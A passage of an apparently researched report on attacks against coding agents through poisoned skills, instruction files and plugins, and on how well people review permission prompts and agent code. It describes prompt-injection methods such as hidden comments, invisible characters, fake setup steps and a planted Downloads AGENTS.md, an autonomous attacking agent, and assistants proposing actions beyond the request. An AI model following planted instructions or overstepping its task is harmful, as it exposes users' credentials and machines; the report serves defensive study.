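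Someone later corrected at least one copy. The March 7 security audit in skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026) shows one of the affected skills using the real jscodeshift. Correcting the original does not automatically update copies made by hand.

### Invented skills and owners

Agents also invent names of skills. Yuan and colleagues asked 12 combinations of models and agents to recommend skills, using 5,000 questions from developer forums and 10,000 descriptions of real skills. They counted a name as invented only if they could not find it in the registries or on GitHub. Depending on the combination, between 6.5 and 62.0 percent of the distinct names recommended were invented.

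These rates aren't directly comparable with those for packages. Yuan and colleagues counted each name once per system, however often the system recommended it, whereas the package studies counted every mention. A popular real skill therefore counts no more than an invented one that appeared once. Agents also often recommended nothing; Claude Code named no skill for 90.9 percent of the prompts, and 81 of the 234 names it did give were invented.

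Searching the web did not solve the problem, although most of the systems had a search tool and instructions to check. A search for "file-system-operations" finds many pages about file systems, which may convince the agent that a skill with that name exists. The systems also repeated invented names often enough for an attacker to predict them. In a test that ran each of 500 prompts ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name for each prompt in 7.8 runs on average.

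To test whether an invented name could lead to an installation, the researchers created a harmless skill on GitHub called classification-model-builder, a name that Claude Code often invented for one of the prompts. Claude Code recommended it again and, when they told it to install the skill, found their repository and installed it. This was one demonstration with a name chosen for the purpose, but it shows that Claude Code can invent a skill's name and then install a skill that someone else has published under that name.

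Agents can also get a project's name right but its owner wrong. People tend to remember a project's name but not its owner, so they may ask an agent to download "librepods" without saying who owns it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models invented the owner for 92 percent of recent popular repositories, although its main test set included only ten such projects. An attacker may be able to register the invented owner's name and publish a malicious project there. Including the owner's name in a package's or skill's address therefore gives less protection.

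The researchers then tried complete attacks with names that models were likely to invent. Coding assistants fetched the planted repository and followed its instructions in 20 to 65 percent of attempts. OpenClaw and two similar assistants fetched and followed planted skills in 40 to 100 percent of attempts. Each test had only 10 or 20 attempts, and the researchers had picked names that seemed likely to work, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary installation goes wrong.

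### Defenses that work on names

Registries can stop attackers from registering dangerous names. npm replaces some malicious packages with harmless placeholders, and the models Churilov tested still suggested 13 of those names. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, but its security team told Churilov that 41 of the invented names on the original shared list were still available to register. Reserving the most common invented names would help with skills too. In the repeated-prompt test by Yuan and colleagues, the top 500 names accounted for 57 percent of invented recommendations. The rest would be harder to block because most invented names came from only one system.

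Asking a model to check its own suggestions works poorly. When Yuan and colleagues asked models whether particular skills existed, the models rejected about 90 percent of the names, including most of the real ones. Requiring two models to suggest the same name removed 92.8 percent of the invented names, but also more than half of the real ones.

Models invent fewer names when they are given real ones to choose from. Yuan and colleagues retrieved the ten closest real skills for each request and told the model to recommend only from that list. Across four open-weight models, the share of invented names fell from 40.8 to 3.2 percent. The models still recommended the correct skill at most 16 percent of the time, so users would often get a real skill that was wrong for the job, or none at all. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* found that a similar lookup reduced the share of invented Python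 packages from 24.7 to 11.5 percent, while three methods that changed how the model chose its words increased it.

Looking up a package name can confirm only that it exists, and an attacker can register an invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions as probable inventions. About half were already on PyPI, but a classifier flagged them because their descriptions or other details looked suspicious. Some may be legitimate, since one came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The most frequent was "pil", a short name for the image library Pillow. An agent that checked only whether "pil" existed would have gone ahead with installing it.

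Eriksen therefore advises skill authors to check that a package exists and that the expected person or company published it. For private packages, a company can use an npm scope it owns, so no outsider can publish a public package with the same full name.

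## Can a file be poisoned without deceiving the person who uses it?

In most attacks so far, a person or an agent picked something malicious because its description, popularity or name was misleading. But a developer who picks well can still end up with a poisoned file. An attacker may deceive the project maintainer who decides which changes to accept, or steal the access that a trusted publisher uses to release new versions. In a few cases, the attacker may not need to deceive anyone.

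### Changes that pass as documentation

Before an open-source project accepts a stranger's pull request, a maintainer usually reads it, and automated tests check that the program still works. Neither check works well on an instruction file. The tests run the project's own program, which normally never reads the file, so they pass even if the file is poisoned. The maintainer sees changed text in Markdown, a format that projects also use for documentation. A line about running a setup script looks as harmless as it would in a manual, but an agent may act on it.

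Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* points out that code editors also act on agents' rules and settings files automatically. A maintainer who sees such a file only as configuration may approve a change that contains instructions for every contributor's agent. AIR's landing-page skill entered a popular repository through an ordinary pull request.

The operators of a campaign called TrapDoor tried the same route with real malware. Notebookcheck reports that they opened pull requests against Browser Use, LangChain and LangFlow, three popular tools for building AI agents, to test whether poisoned rules files and CLAUDE.md files would survive normal code review. They hid the instructions in invisible characters, as Pillar did in its demonstration. To an agent, the instructions looked like a routine security scan, but the scan sent secrets from the developer's machine to the attacker.

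An automated attacker targeted an instruction file more openly. Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) reconstructs the attacks from pull requests and build logs. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection against such attacks, but other sources corroborate the campaign. Robinson (2026) warned of it in an Open Source Security Foundation advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, and Datadog, one of the targets, found the malicious contributions in its own repositories.

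Most of these attacks needed no maintainer's approval. Many projects run automated jobs on incoming pull requests, and some of those jobs ran the submitted code with the project's own permissions. The attacker used this method to steal an access token from Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The token had enough access to delete years of releases and add a suspicious file to Trivy's extension for code editors.

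The attacker targeted the CLAUDE.md file of a project called ambient-code/platform, which used Claude Code to review each pull request automatically. The attacker's pull request replaced 109 lines of project documentation in that file with friendly, casual instructions to add a comment to the project's README file, commit the change, and post a review calling the pull request approved and ready to merge. The review job downloaded the attacker's copy of the project and had Claude read its CLAUDE.md as the "master project instructions", so the poisoned file entered the model's context before any maintainer had accepted it.

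Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the attack and warned the maintainers. The attacker then opened a second pull request that presented the instructions as normal project review guidelines. Claude refused again and told the maintainers not to merge it, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

Sharma adds that the project allowed Claude to read pull requests and comment on them but not to edit files, so the change to the README would have failed anyway. These limits would not have stopped the false approval, which required only a comment and was the part of the attack aimed at a person. A maintainer who relied on the automated review might have merged the file, which would then have loaded in later Claude Code sessions on the project.

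Two refusals by one model are encouraging but don't show that automated reviewers are generally safe. The attacker asked for vandalism and a false approval, neither of which belongs in a code review. In the tests described earlier, agents more often carried out instructions that looked like routine setup.

### Stolen access to trusted software

An attacker who can publish under a trusted name doesn't need to imitate it. In September 2025, someone posing as npm's support staff emailed the maintainer of chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages that many programs depend on, and asked him to update his two-factor login. He entered his details on a fake npm site, and the attacker used his account to publish malicious versions of his packages. Anyone who installed them got the right package from the right account, so checking the name would not have helped. That malware redirected cryptocurrency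 payments and did not target agents, but in 2026 other attackers used poisoned packages to reach agents' files.

Hive Security describes two waves of npm malware that did this.

| Wave | Date | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Shai-Hulud | May 19, 2026 | 323 | 639 |
| Miasma | June 3, 2026 | 57 | At least 286 |

The malware was a worm, so it spread by itself. It collected credentials from each infected machine and prepared to publish more poisoned packages through any npm account it could reach. A publisher could lose control of an account just by installing an infected package, without answering a fraudulent email. Packages with many trusted publishers were easier to poison because access to any one of their accounts was enough. The May wave hit packages from AntV, a family of charting tools. Some of these packages had as many as 18 people with publishing rights.

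In the May wave, the worm also added a hook to Claude Code's settings so that its code ran whenever a session started. Hooks don't depend on the model, so even a model that refuses every malicious instruction offers no protection. Deleting the infected package doesn't remove the hook, which is in a separate file. If the developer shares the project's settings with colleagues, the hook can spread to their machines.

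On July 8, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which closed one of the main routes for such malware. *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) reports that less than a month later, a new version of the worm used agent and editor configuration files to run when a developer opened a repository or started an agent session. The paper presents this as a shift away from installation scripts, but the May wave had already used hooks, so npm's change probably sped up a shift that had already begun.

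These worms mostly changed settings, whereas TrapDoor wrote instructions for the model to read. Either way, a file that the developer wrote, or that came with a trusted project, now also contains an attacker's settings or instructions, even though the developer never chose to install anything from a stranger.

### The altered Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* says that the copy sent details about the computer to the attacker and tried to give the attacker remote login access. On most machines the remote login would have failed, partly because of errors in the malicious code.

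OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) traced the malicious version to Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. It raised the possibility that someone had compromised the extension owner's account there, but said the cause was still unknown.

Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* gave a different explanation. The attacker had used a stolen credential to place the malicious copy directly in the cache, the store of ready copies from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions. Open VSX had never held that copy, Anthropic had not published it, and nobody had broken into Anthropic's publishing account.

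The attack had begun at Fireworks, an outside company that Cursor used to train and run AI models. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it, and the attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions. A few of those records contained credentials that Cursor had not removed. The attacker used them to get into other internal tools, and found more data there and eventually the credential for the marketplace. In its account, Cursor does not mention phishing or any other deception.

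Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received the malicious copy. Some may have received it without doing anything, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default (Owen, 2026, *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means*). The extension was a program, not an instruction file, but an attacker with the same access to a store of skills or plugins could alter instruction files in the same way. Cursor runs a separate marketplace for agent plugins and says the attack did not affect plugins from there.

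### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 22, 2026) describes a poisoned file that may have reached its target without deceiving anybody. The security firm says its monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The agent loaded the file just as it would have in a project.

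According to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the 13-kilobyte file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented the installation as a way to set up tools before starting the user's task. This fake prerequisite was like those in ClawHavoc but addressed only the agent. Forever could not find out how the file had arrived.

According to Forever, a website may have put the file in the Downloads folder. A web page can make a browser save a file there without a click, and the page's author chooses the file's name and contents. This has long been a minor danger for programs because operating systems ask the user for approval before running one from the internet. They don't ask before an agent reads a text file.

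To test the whole sequence, the researchers built a web page that saved a file to Downloads as the visitor left, and ran the customer's original AGENTS.md with Codex inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file, then fetched and ran the real malicious package. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* reports that the attack succeeded in over 90 percent of Forever's tests on Codex and about half of those on Claude Code. The planted file first had the agent change its own configuration. The attacker could then run malware on the machine or steal the token that kept the user logged in to the agent.

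About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder, and Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there. The customers are companies, and a company may count even if only one employee did this once, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all developers work this way. But there are ordinary reasons to do it. Someone might ask an agent to sort old downloads or look over a project they have just unpacked. A CLAUDE.md planted in Downloads could affect even an agent that starts in the unpacked project's own folder, because Claude Code also loads the CLAUDE.md files in the folders above it.

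Forever also found that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. An agent could therefore visit the malicious page itself, with nobody watching the screen when the download arrives.

The article's full title says that attackers are dropping instructions into Downloads folders "from the web", which is more than the evidence supports. The tests show that a website can plant the file, but not that one did so on the customer's machine. Other malware could have left it there, or an employee could have downloaded it deliberately and forgotten. If someone persuaded the employee to download it, the case would be another example of a deceived user. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) also notes that the figures come from Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents.

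Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. This seems too pessimistic, because an agent could ask the user before loading an instruction file from Downloads, as Claude Code already does for imports from outside the working folder. For now, protection depends on the user. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) advises people never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control.

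### Plugins that could change despite a review

A cautious user might install only plugins that a marketplace has reviewed. The marketplace can guard against later changes by pinning each plugin to the exact version that the reviewers saw. Git, which most developers use to store and share code, identifies each saved version by a 40-character fingerprint called a commit hash. The marketplace records the hash, and the agent is supposed to install the matching version.

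In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that four major coding agents did not check whether they had received the right version. A repository can contain branches, which are parallel lines of work that the owner names. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that the owner could name a branch after the pinned hash and so lead the agent to different code, while the pin still looked correct. If automatic updates were on, the malicious version could arrive and run without the user clicking anything.

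Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gave the state of the repairs on September 21:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed from version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed from version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | Discontinued, so no fix to come |

AIR Security stresses that careful users were exposed too, because the attack worked on a plugin that a trusted marketplace had reviewed and pinned. This is correct, but the headline's "millions of agents affected" counts agents with the flaw, not victims. The branch trick doesn't work on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so for three of the four agents the attacker needed a plugin hosted elsewhere. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that this restriction did not prevent.

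The attacker also needed control of the plugin's repository. One way to get it is to write a harmless plugin and have a marketplace approve it, which deceives the reviewers about what will come later. Another is to steal the owner's login. AIR's study of 925 skills suggests a way that deceives nobody. AIR Security says it gained control of those skills by taking over the repositories behind them. With control gained in any of these ways, an attacker could have used Plugin4Shell to attack users who had pinned the version they trusted.

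### Are people the main way in?

The evidence from skill registries supports the claim that attackers get in mainly by deceiving users. All 335 ClawHavoc skills depended on someone choosing to install them, and so did the copied Paperclip skills. The evidence against the claim is one file of unknown origin in a Downloads folder and a flaw in pinning that researchers found and reported. Attackers have had little reason to try anything harder while a fake setup step keeps working.

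The claim is weaker for files that arrive through software people already use. The May worm reached 323 npm packages, nearly as many as there were ClawHavoc skills, and the developers who installed those packages had not mistaken them for something else. Attacks that use stolen access can therefore reach a similar scale to those that use deception, although counts of packages and skills don't show which attack reached more machines.

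Almost every security failure involves a mistake by somebody. Here, Fireworks exposed a key, and the maintainers of ambient-code/platform let any GitHub user trigger their automated reviewer. If such earlier mistakes are enough to support the claim, then it is true of almost any attack and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. It is more useful to ask what the user chose to do and what could have stopped the attack.

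| Case | What the user chose to do | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned CLAUDE.md merged into a project | Work on a project they already trusted | A maintainer who reviews the file as code, or a model that refuses |
| Worm that adds a hook | Install or update a known package | Protection of the agent's settings against changes by other programs |
| Altered Claude Code extension | Often nothing, because of automatic updates | A check that the copy matched Anthropic's original |
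| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Start an agent in that folder | Starting it elsewhere, a question before loading the file, or a model that refuses |
| Plugin4Shell | Install a reviewed plugin | A check by the agent that it had received the pinned version |

The user could have prevented the attack with an easy change of habit only in the Downloads case. Teaching developers to distrust strangers' skills would have protected many people from ClawHavoc but done little in the other four cases, where maintainers, marketplaces and the companies that make agents were better placed to act.

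## Would a careful developer notice?

A developer who installs a stranger's skill can catch a problem by reading the files first, refusing a suspicious request from the agent, or checking the code it produces. When Pillar reported its Rules File Backdoor, Cursor and GitHub replied that users were responsible for such checks. Researchers have since collected some evidence on how well people do them.

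### Reading the file before installing it

Most instruction files are in Markdown, which uses simple marks for headings, lists and links. Sites such as GitHub display these files as formatted pages, which are easier to read but can leave out some of the text. For example, the formatted page does not show comments, which are notes for people who edit the file. The model may still receive the whole file, so a developer who reads only the formatted page may approve a skill without seeing all of it.

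Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, added a comment containing malicious instructions to an otherwise legitimate skill. The comment led both models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to include plans to use sensitive tools in their answers. A short defensive prompt helped. Someone reading the formatted page would not have seen the comment, though the experiment did not test human readers.

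A developer who opens the raw file can see comments but not invisible characters, which Pillar used in its demonstration. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, an article on a security blog, describes hiding text this way in a real skill from OpenAI. Some models, including Gemini, Claude and Grok, are known to treat such characters as instructions. Reading more carefully doesn't help, so the developer needs an editor or another program that marks unusual characters.

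Attackers also hide text in real skills. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), VirusTotal's follow-up to its October 2026 analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, covers this technique. But attackers don't need to hide text, and many of the ClawHavoc skills had the harmful command in plain view. Hiding text is also risky for the attacker, because a reader who finds it will have trouble thinking of an innocent reason for it, as they easily could for a visible setup step.

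A reader may find nothing suspicious in a plain, well-written instruction because the danger lies outside the text, as with the ownership of the web address in AIR's landing-page skill. The security firm Socket describes a skill that leads to malware somewhere else as "clean at rest". Facts like this can also change after the reader has checked them because, as Hoppe stresses, people review a skill at one time and run it at another.

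Trying the skill out may not help either. In November 2026, AIR described a campaign it calls TrojanPony, in which an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports that the copies kept the functions of the originals, so users were unlikely to notice anything wrong. Meanwhile, the malware set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore certain items, then installed a trojan that could fetch password-stealing components and survive a restart.

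ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains how the malware started. Each skill included a renamed copy of the genuine Windows updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater loads a file of shared code from its own folder, and the attacker had put a malicious file there. A developer who checked the updater's digital signature would have found it valid. Asking why the skill needed a Windows program at all would have been more useful.

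AIR counted 487 affected repositories on November 26, of which 413 were forks of the malicious skills. Hundreds of people may have copied a skill without noticing the problem, but some of the forks could be artificial, since AIR suspects that someone inflated the stars on five of the malicious repositories.

Reading the files catches careless attacks if the reader recognizes a visible command as unusual. The main obstacle is the amount of text. A developer with 30 skills as long as those in ClawHavoc's first wave would have 15,000 to 21,000 lines to read, and more whenever an author updated one.

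### What a permission prompt reveals

If the reader doesn't notice that a file is poisoned, the agent may still ask before it acts. The prompt usually shows a command, but the user can't always tell from a command what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `cargo build`, which builds a program written in the language Rust. If the project depends on a malicious package, this command can also read the user's key for logging in to servers and change the command-line settings, though the user sees only the familiar `cargo build`.

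The researchers collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that misused files or had flaws that would let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 cases. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (some cases had both problems). One prompt was only a request to run a setup script, and approving it let any code in the script run. A malicious script in a skill could produce the same prompt.

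These figures can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely report a prompt that worked. Most of the cases weren't attacks, and only 21 involved prompt injection. But the reports give some idea of which kinds of harm people notice. In those that recorded whether the user knew about the harm, 83 percent of users noticed it immediately and 8 percent never did. The unnoticed cases typically involved credential theft, which is also the purpose of many malicious skills. Security researchers reported these cases. Victims can't report a theft they don't know about, so the true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher.

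### How closely developers read the prompts

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, half of whom used coding agents daily (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They asked how often each developer approved, without close review, seven types of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet.

About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This difference could be due to chance, so reviewing code carefully was not a reliable sign that a developer also reviewed actions carefully.

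The 61 percent figure may overstate how careless developers are, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the seven types this way. Among all respondents, 21 percent often let an agent read secrets and other sensitive files without a close look, the lowest share for any type. The highest was 36 percent, for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. That figure matters more for fake prerequisites, which usually begin with a download. Wu and colleagues also note that it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk action quickly.

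Developers who knew about the dangers reported less caution. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

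Wu and colleagues suggest that answering a permission prompt makes different demands from reviewing code. A code reviewer examines finished work and can come back to it, but a user facing a prompt has to interrupt a task and predict what a command will do. People may also pay less attention as prompts repeat. Developers who know the risks may prefer to watch the agent at work, and 57 percent of the respondents said they watched its output and stepped in when needed.

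The survey can't establish which explanation is right or whether learning about incidents changes anyone's behavior. Some developers may have learned about the risks because a careless approval went wrong. People who follow security news may also be more willing to admit a bad habit. The question about incidents was also broad enough to include agents writing passwords into code, so the answers don't show how someone who had read about ClawHavoc would behave.

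Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines that changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues think a diff may help because it gives the developer something concrete to check.

### Rules of thumb and self-reports

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about how they decide whether to approve permission requests. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories"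 about agents, the opposite of the pattern in Wu and colleagues' survey.

Such answers depend heavily on the question. Fewer than half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, but 70.1 percent said elsewhere in the same survey that they paid close attention to permissions. People also tend to overestimate how careful they are, and the researchers think the true share who had become less careful is probably higher than reported.

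The respondents' rules of thumb suit an agent that makes honest mistakes better than one that follows a poisoned file.

| Rule of thumb | Share of respondents | How a poisoned file could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to allow read-only access | 98.1% | Stealing a password starts with reading a file |
| More careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% | Theft may need none of these |
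| Less willing to allow an action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% | A fake prerequisite presents the action as part of the task |
| Never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% | A script can read the data without the prompt mentioning it |
| Never allow administrator rights | 56.1% | The agent can already read the user's own files |

Refusing all access to sensitive data is the strongest of these rules, because it doesn't depend on whether the request seems reasonable. But users can apply it only if they can tell that an action involves sensitive data. Many respondents seemed aware of this problem, and 57.9 percent wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done.

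### What people approve when someone counts

Companies that make agents can count approvals instead of asking users about them. Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and connect it with approval fatigue, in which people stop considering each request because there are so many. The figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of an agent's requests are harmless and even a user who studied each one would approve nearly all of them. It also doesn't show whether the harmful requests are among the 7 percent that users refuse.

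An experiment can test whether users notice requests they should refuse, because the researcher knows which ones those are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, a model approved eight actions automatically and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request.

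| Extra action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people asked about ten |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% |
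| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% |

People in the first group approved 94.1 percent of the actions that the task required, but only 40.3 percent of the extra ones. Excluding the call to the airport, which many people might welcome, they approved about a third of the extra actions. This is much better than approving everything, but it would be a poor defense against a malicious skill, which may need only one approval to steal a password.

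The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that fatigue is the main problem. The second group saw about half as many prompts but approved at least as many of the extra actions. However, even the first group made only 18 decisions, in about two and a half minutes, whereas a long coding session can produce hundreds of prompts.

A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or make the assistant ask first. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions the assistant asked about. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. People in all three groups felt highly in control, which suggests that this feeling is not a good guide to how well someone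 is supervising an agent.

Developers might do better than Yan's participants because they understand more about computers. They might also do worse, since Yan described each action in plain language, whereas a coding agent often displays a command. The simulation involved no real money or accounts, the extra actions were overeager rather than malicious, and some participants may have wanted the travel insurance.

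### Stepping in while the agent works

There is also evidence that people supervise agents in ways that approval rates don't measure. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic study from February 2026, based on records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. This fits the idea that developers shift their attention from individual requests to the work as a whole. The study is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it is based on what people did.

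Interrupting the agent probably works better for catching mistakes than for preventing theft. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 percent because it had chosen a poor approach. Only 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A poisoned skill that does its visible job well gives the user little reason to interrupt. Stopping the agent after it has sent a password is too late to prevent the theft, although a user who notices can still change the password.

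Better permission prompts may help. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that asks about access to sensitive files and holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In the `cargo build` example, the user would see a request to read the login key instead of a request to build the program. In tests on 11 tasks where a command had hidden harmful effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

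Those results concern the agents' decisions. Wu and colleagues leave open whether previewing an action's effects in a prompt helps people decide better or only makes them feel more confident. Yan's results suggest that clear descriptions alone are not enough, since about a third of the people who were asked about every action still let the assistant read private messages.

### Reviewing the code

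Code review can catch a poisoned file only if the attack changes the code, as Pillar's demonstration did by adding a line to a web page. But a skill can steal a password and then write flawless code, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong.

Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, studied attacks that do leave something in the code. They developed two ways to get insecure code to people who program with ChatGPT. In the first, the attacker gets into the victim's account and changes Custom Instructions, a setting much like a rules file, whose text ChatGPT adds to every request. In the second, a malicious browser extension alters the user's request or the code ChatGPT returns.

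The participants had experience in programming and cybersecurity. Seven of the eight who faced the altered instructions and 10 of the 13 who faced the malicious extension did not notice the resulting vulnerabilities. After experiencing an attack, 13 of the 21 said they had rarely or never considered that one could happen.

Of the 21 participants, 17 missed the flaws. With a sample this small, the true share of reviewers who would miss them could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 95 percent, but even the low end is a majority.

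In the version with altered instructions, the attacker put the instructions in place. The participants never chose to install them, whereas a person who installs a skill can read it first. In June 2025, ChatGPT displayed Custom Instructions only in its settings and sent no alert when they changed. The study therefore gives some evidence about how well people review code, but not about how well they choose instruction files. Someone who knows that an agent is following a stranger's rules file might check the agent's code more carefully, or less carefully because they have already decided that the file is safe.

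Developers report that reviewing an agent's code is hard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 percent had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code their agents produced. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These figures are also self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate such failings.

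Other checks can help the reviewer, but fewer developers use them. In the same survey, 38 percent relied on automated tests and 21 percent on another developer. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because they check whether the program does its job, and a program with a backdoor usually does. Another developer may notice something the first one missed, but has to work through the same plausible-looking code. Only 20 percent kept or checked records of their agents' actions. Such records could reveal a theft that didn't change the code.

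### Whether people can spot a poisoned skill

None of these five studies gave people a mix of clean and poisoned skills and asked which were safe to install. *Beware EviLLM* comes closest because it included altered standing instructions, but it tested whether people noticed the effects on the code. The two surveys asked about habits, Zhong and colleagues studied reports of past problems, and Yan's participants supervised a simulated assistant.

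The security firms' experiments with real skills show that many people install a dangerous skill, but not what proportion of careful readers would reject it. Silverfort and AIR did not record how many of the people who installed their test skills had read the files. Anyone who read a file, became suspicious and left would not appear in the count.

A proper test would count false alarms as well as missed attacks. A developer who rejected every skill that downloads something would avoid most fake prerequisites, but would also lose many useful tools. The test should also compare people looking for an attack, as OpenSourceMalware's researchers were on ClawHub, with people who only want a tool.

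## How common are malicious skills, and how well do scanners find them?

Published estimates of the share of dangerous skills range from about one in 600 to more than one in four. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as dangerous. A malicious skill is one whose author means to harm its users. A vulnerable skill may have an honest author but contains a weakness that someone else could exploit, such as a setup step that installs whatever version of a package is newest. A suspicious skill contains something that a scanner or a reader can't account for, but may be harmless.

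The one-in-four figure comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). They collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and analyzed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, deleted repositories, very short files and skills not in English. Their scanner found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1 percent of those. They use the word for malicious code, careless code and risky patterns because the scanner can't reliably tell them apart. The rate was highest, at 67.4 percent, for security-testing skills, which often need to do alarming things for legitimate reasons.

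The same study reports that 5.2 percent of the skills, or about 1,600, had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", a label the scanner applied automatically. A month later, a team including some of the same researchers ran the suspicious skills from a collection three times as large and confirmed 157 as malicious.

People sometimes confuse these categories when they repeat a figure. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, found at least one security issue in 1,467, and confirmed malicious payloads in 76. But *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Snyk as documenting 1,467 malicious payloads, about 19 times the confirmed number.

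ClawHub's own scanners produce even higher numbers. Xiong and Zhang found that in June 2026, of the 61,990 skills that all three of the registry's scanners covered, 24,148 had been flagged by at least one. The scanners labeled very few of these skills malicious. The scanner that uses a language model had labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

| Source | Registry and date | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
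|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, February 1, 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | About 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | 7.7% |
| Antiy | ClawHub, early 2026 | – | Malicious uploads | 1,184 | – |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, early 2026 | 3,984 | Malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 2026 | 66,157 | Malicious | 627 | 0.95% |
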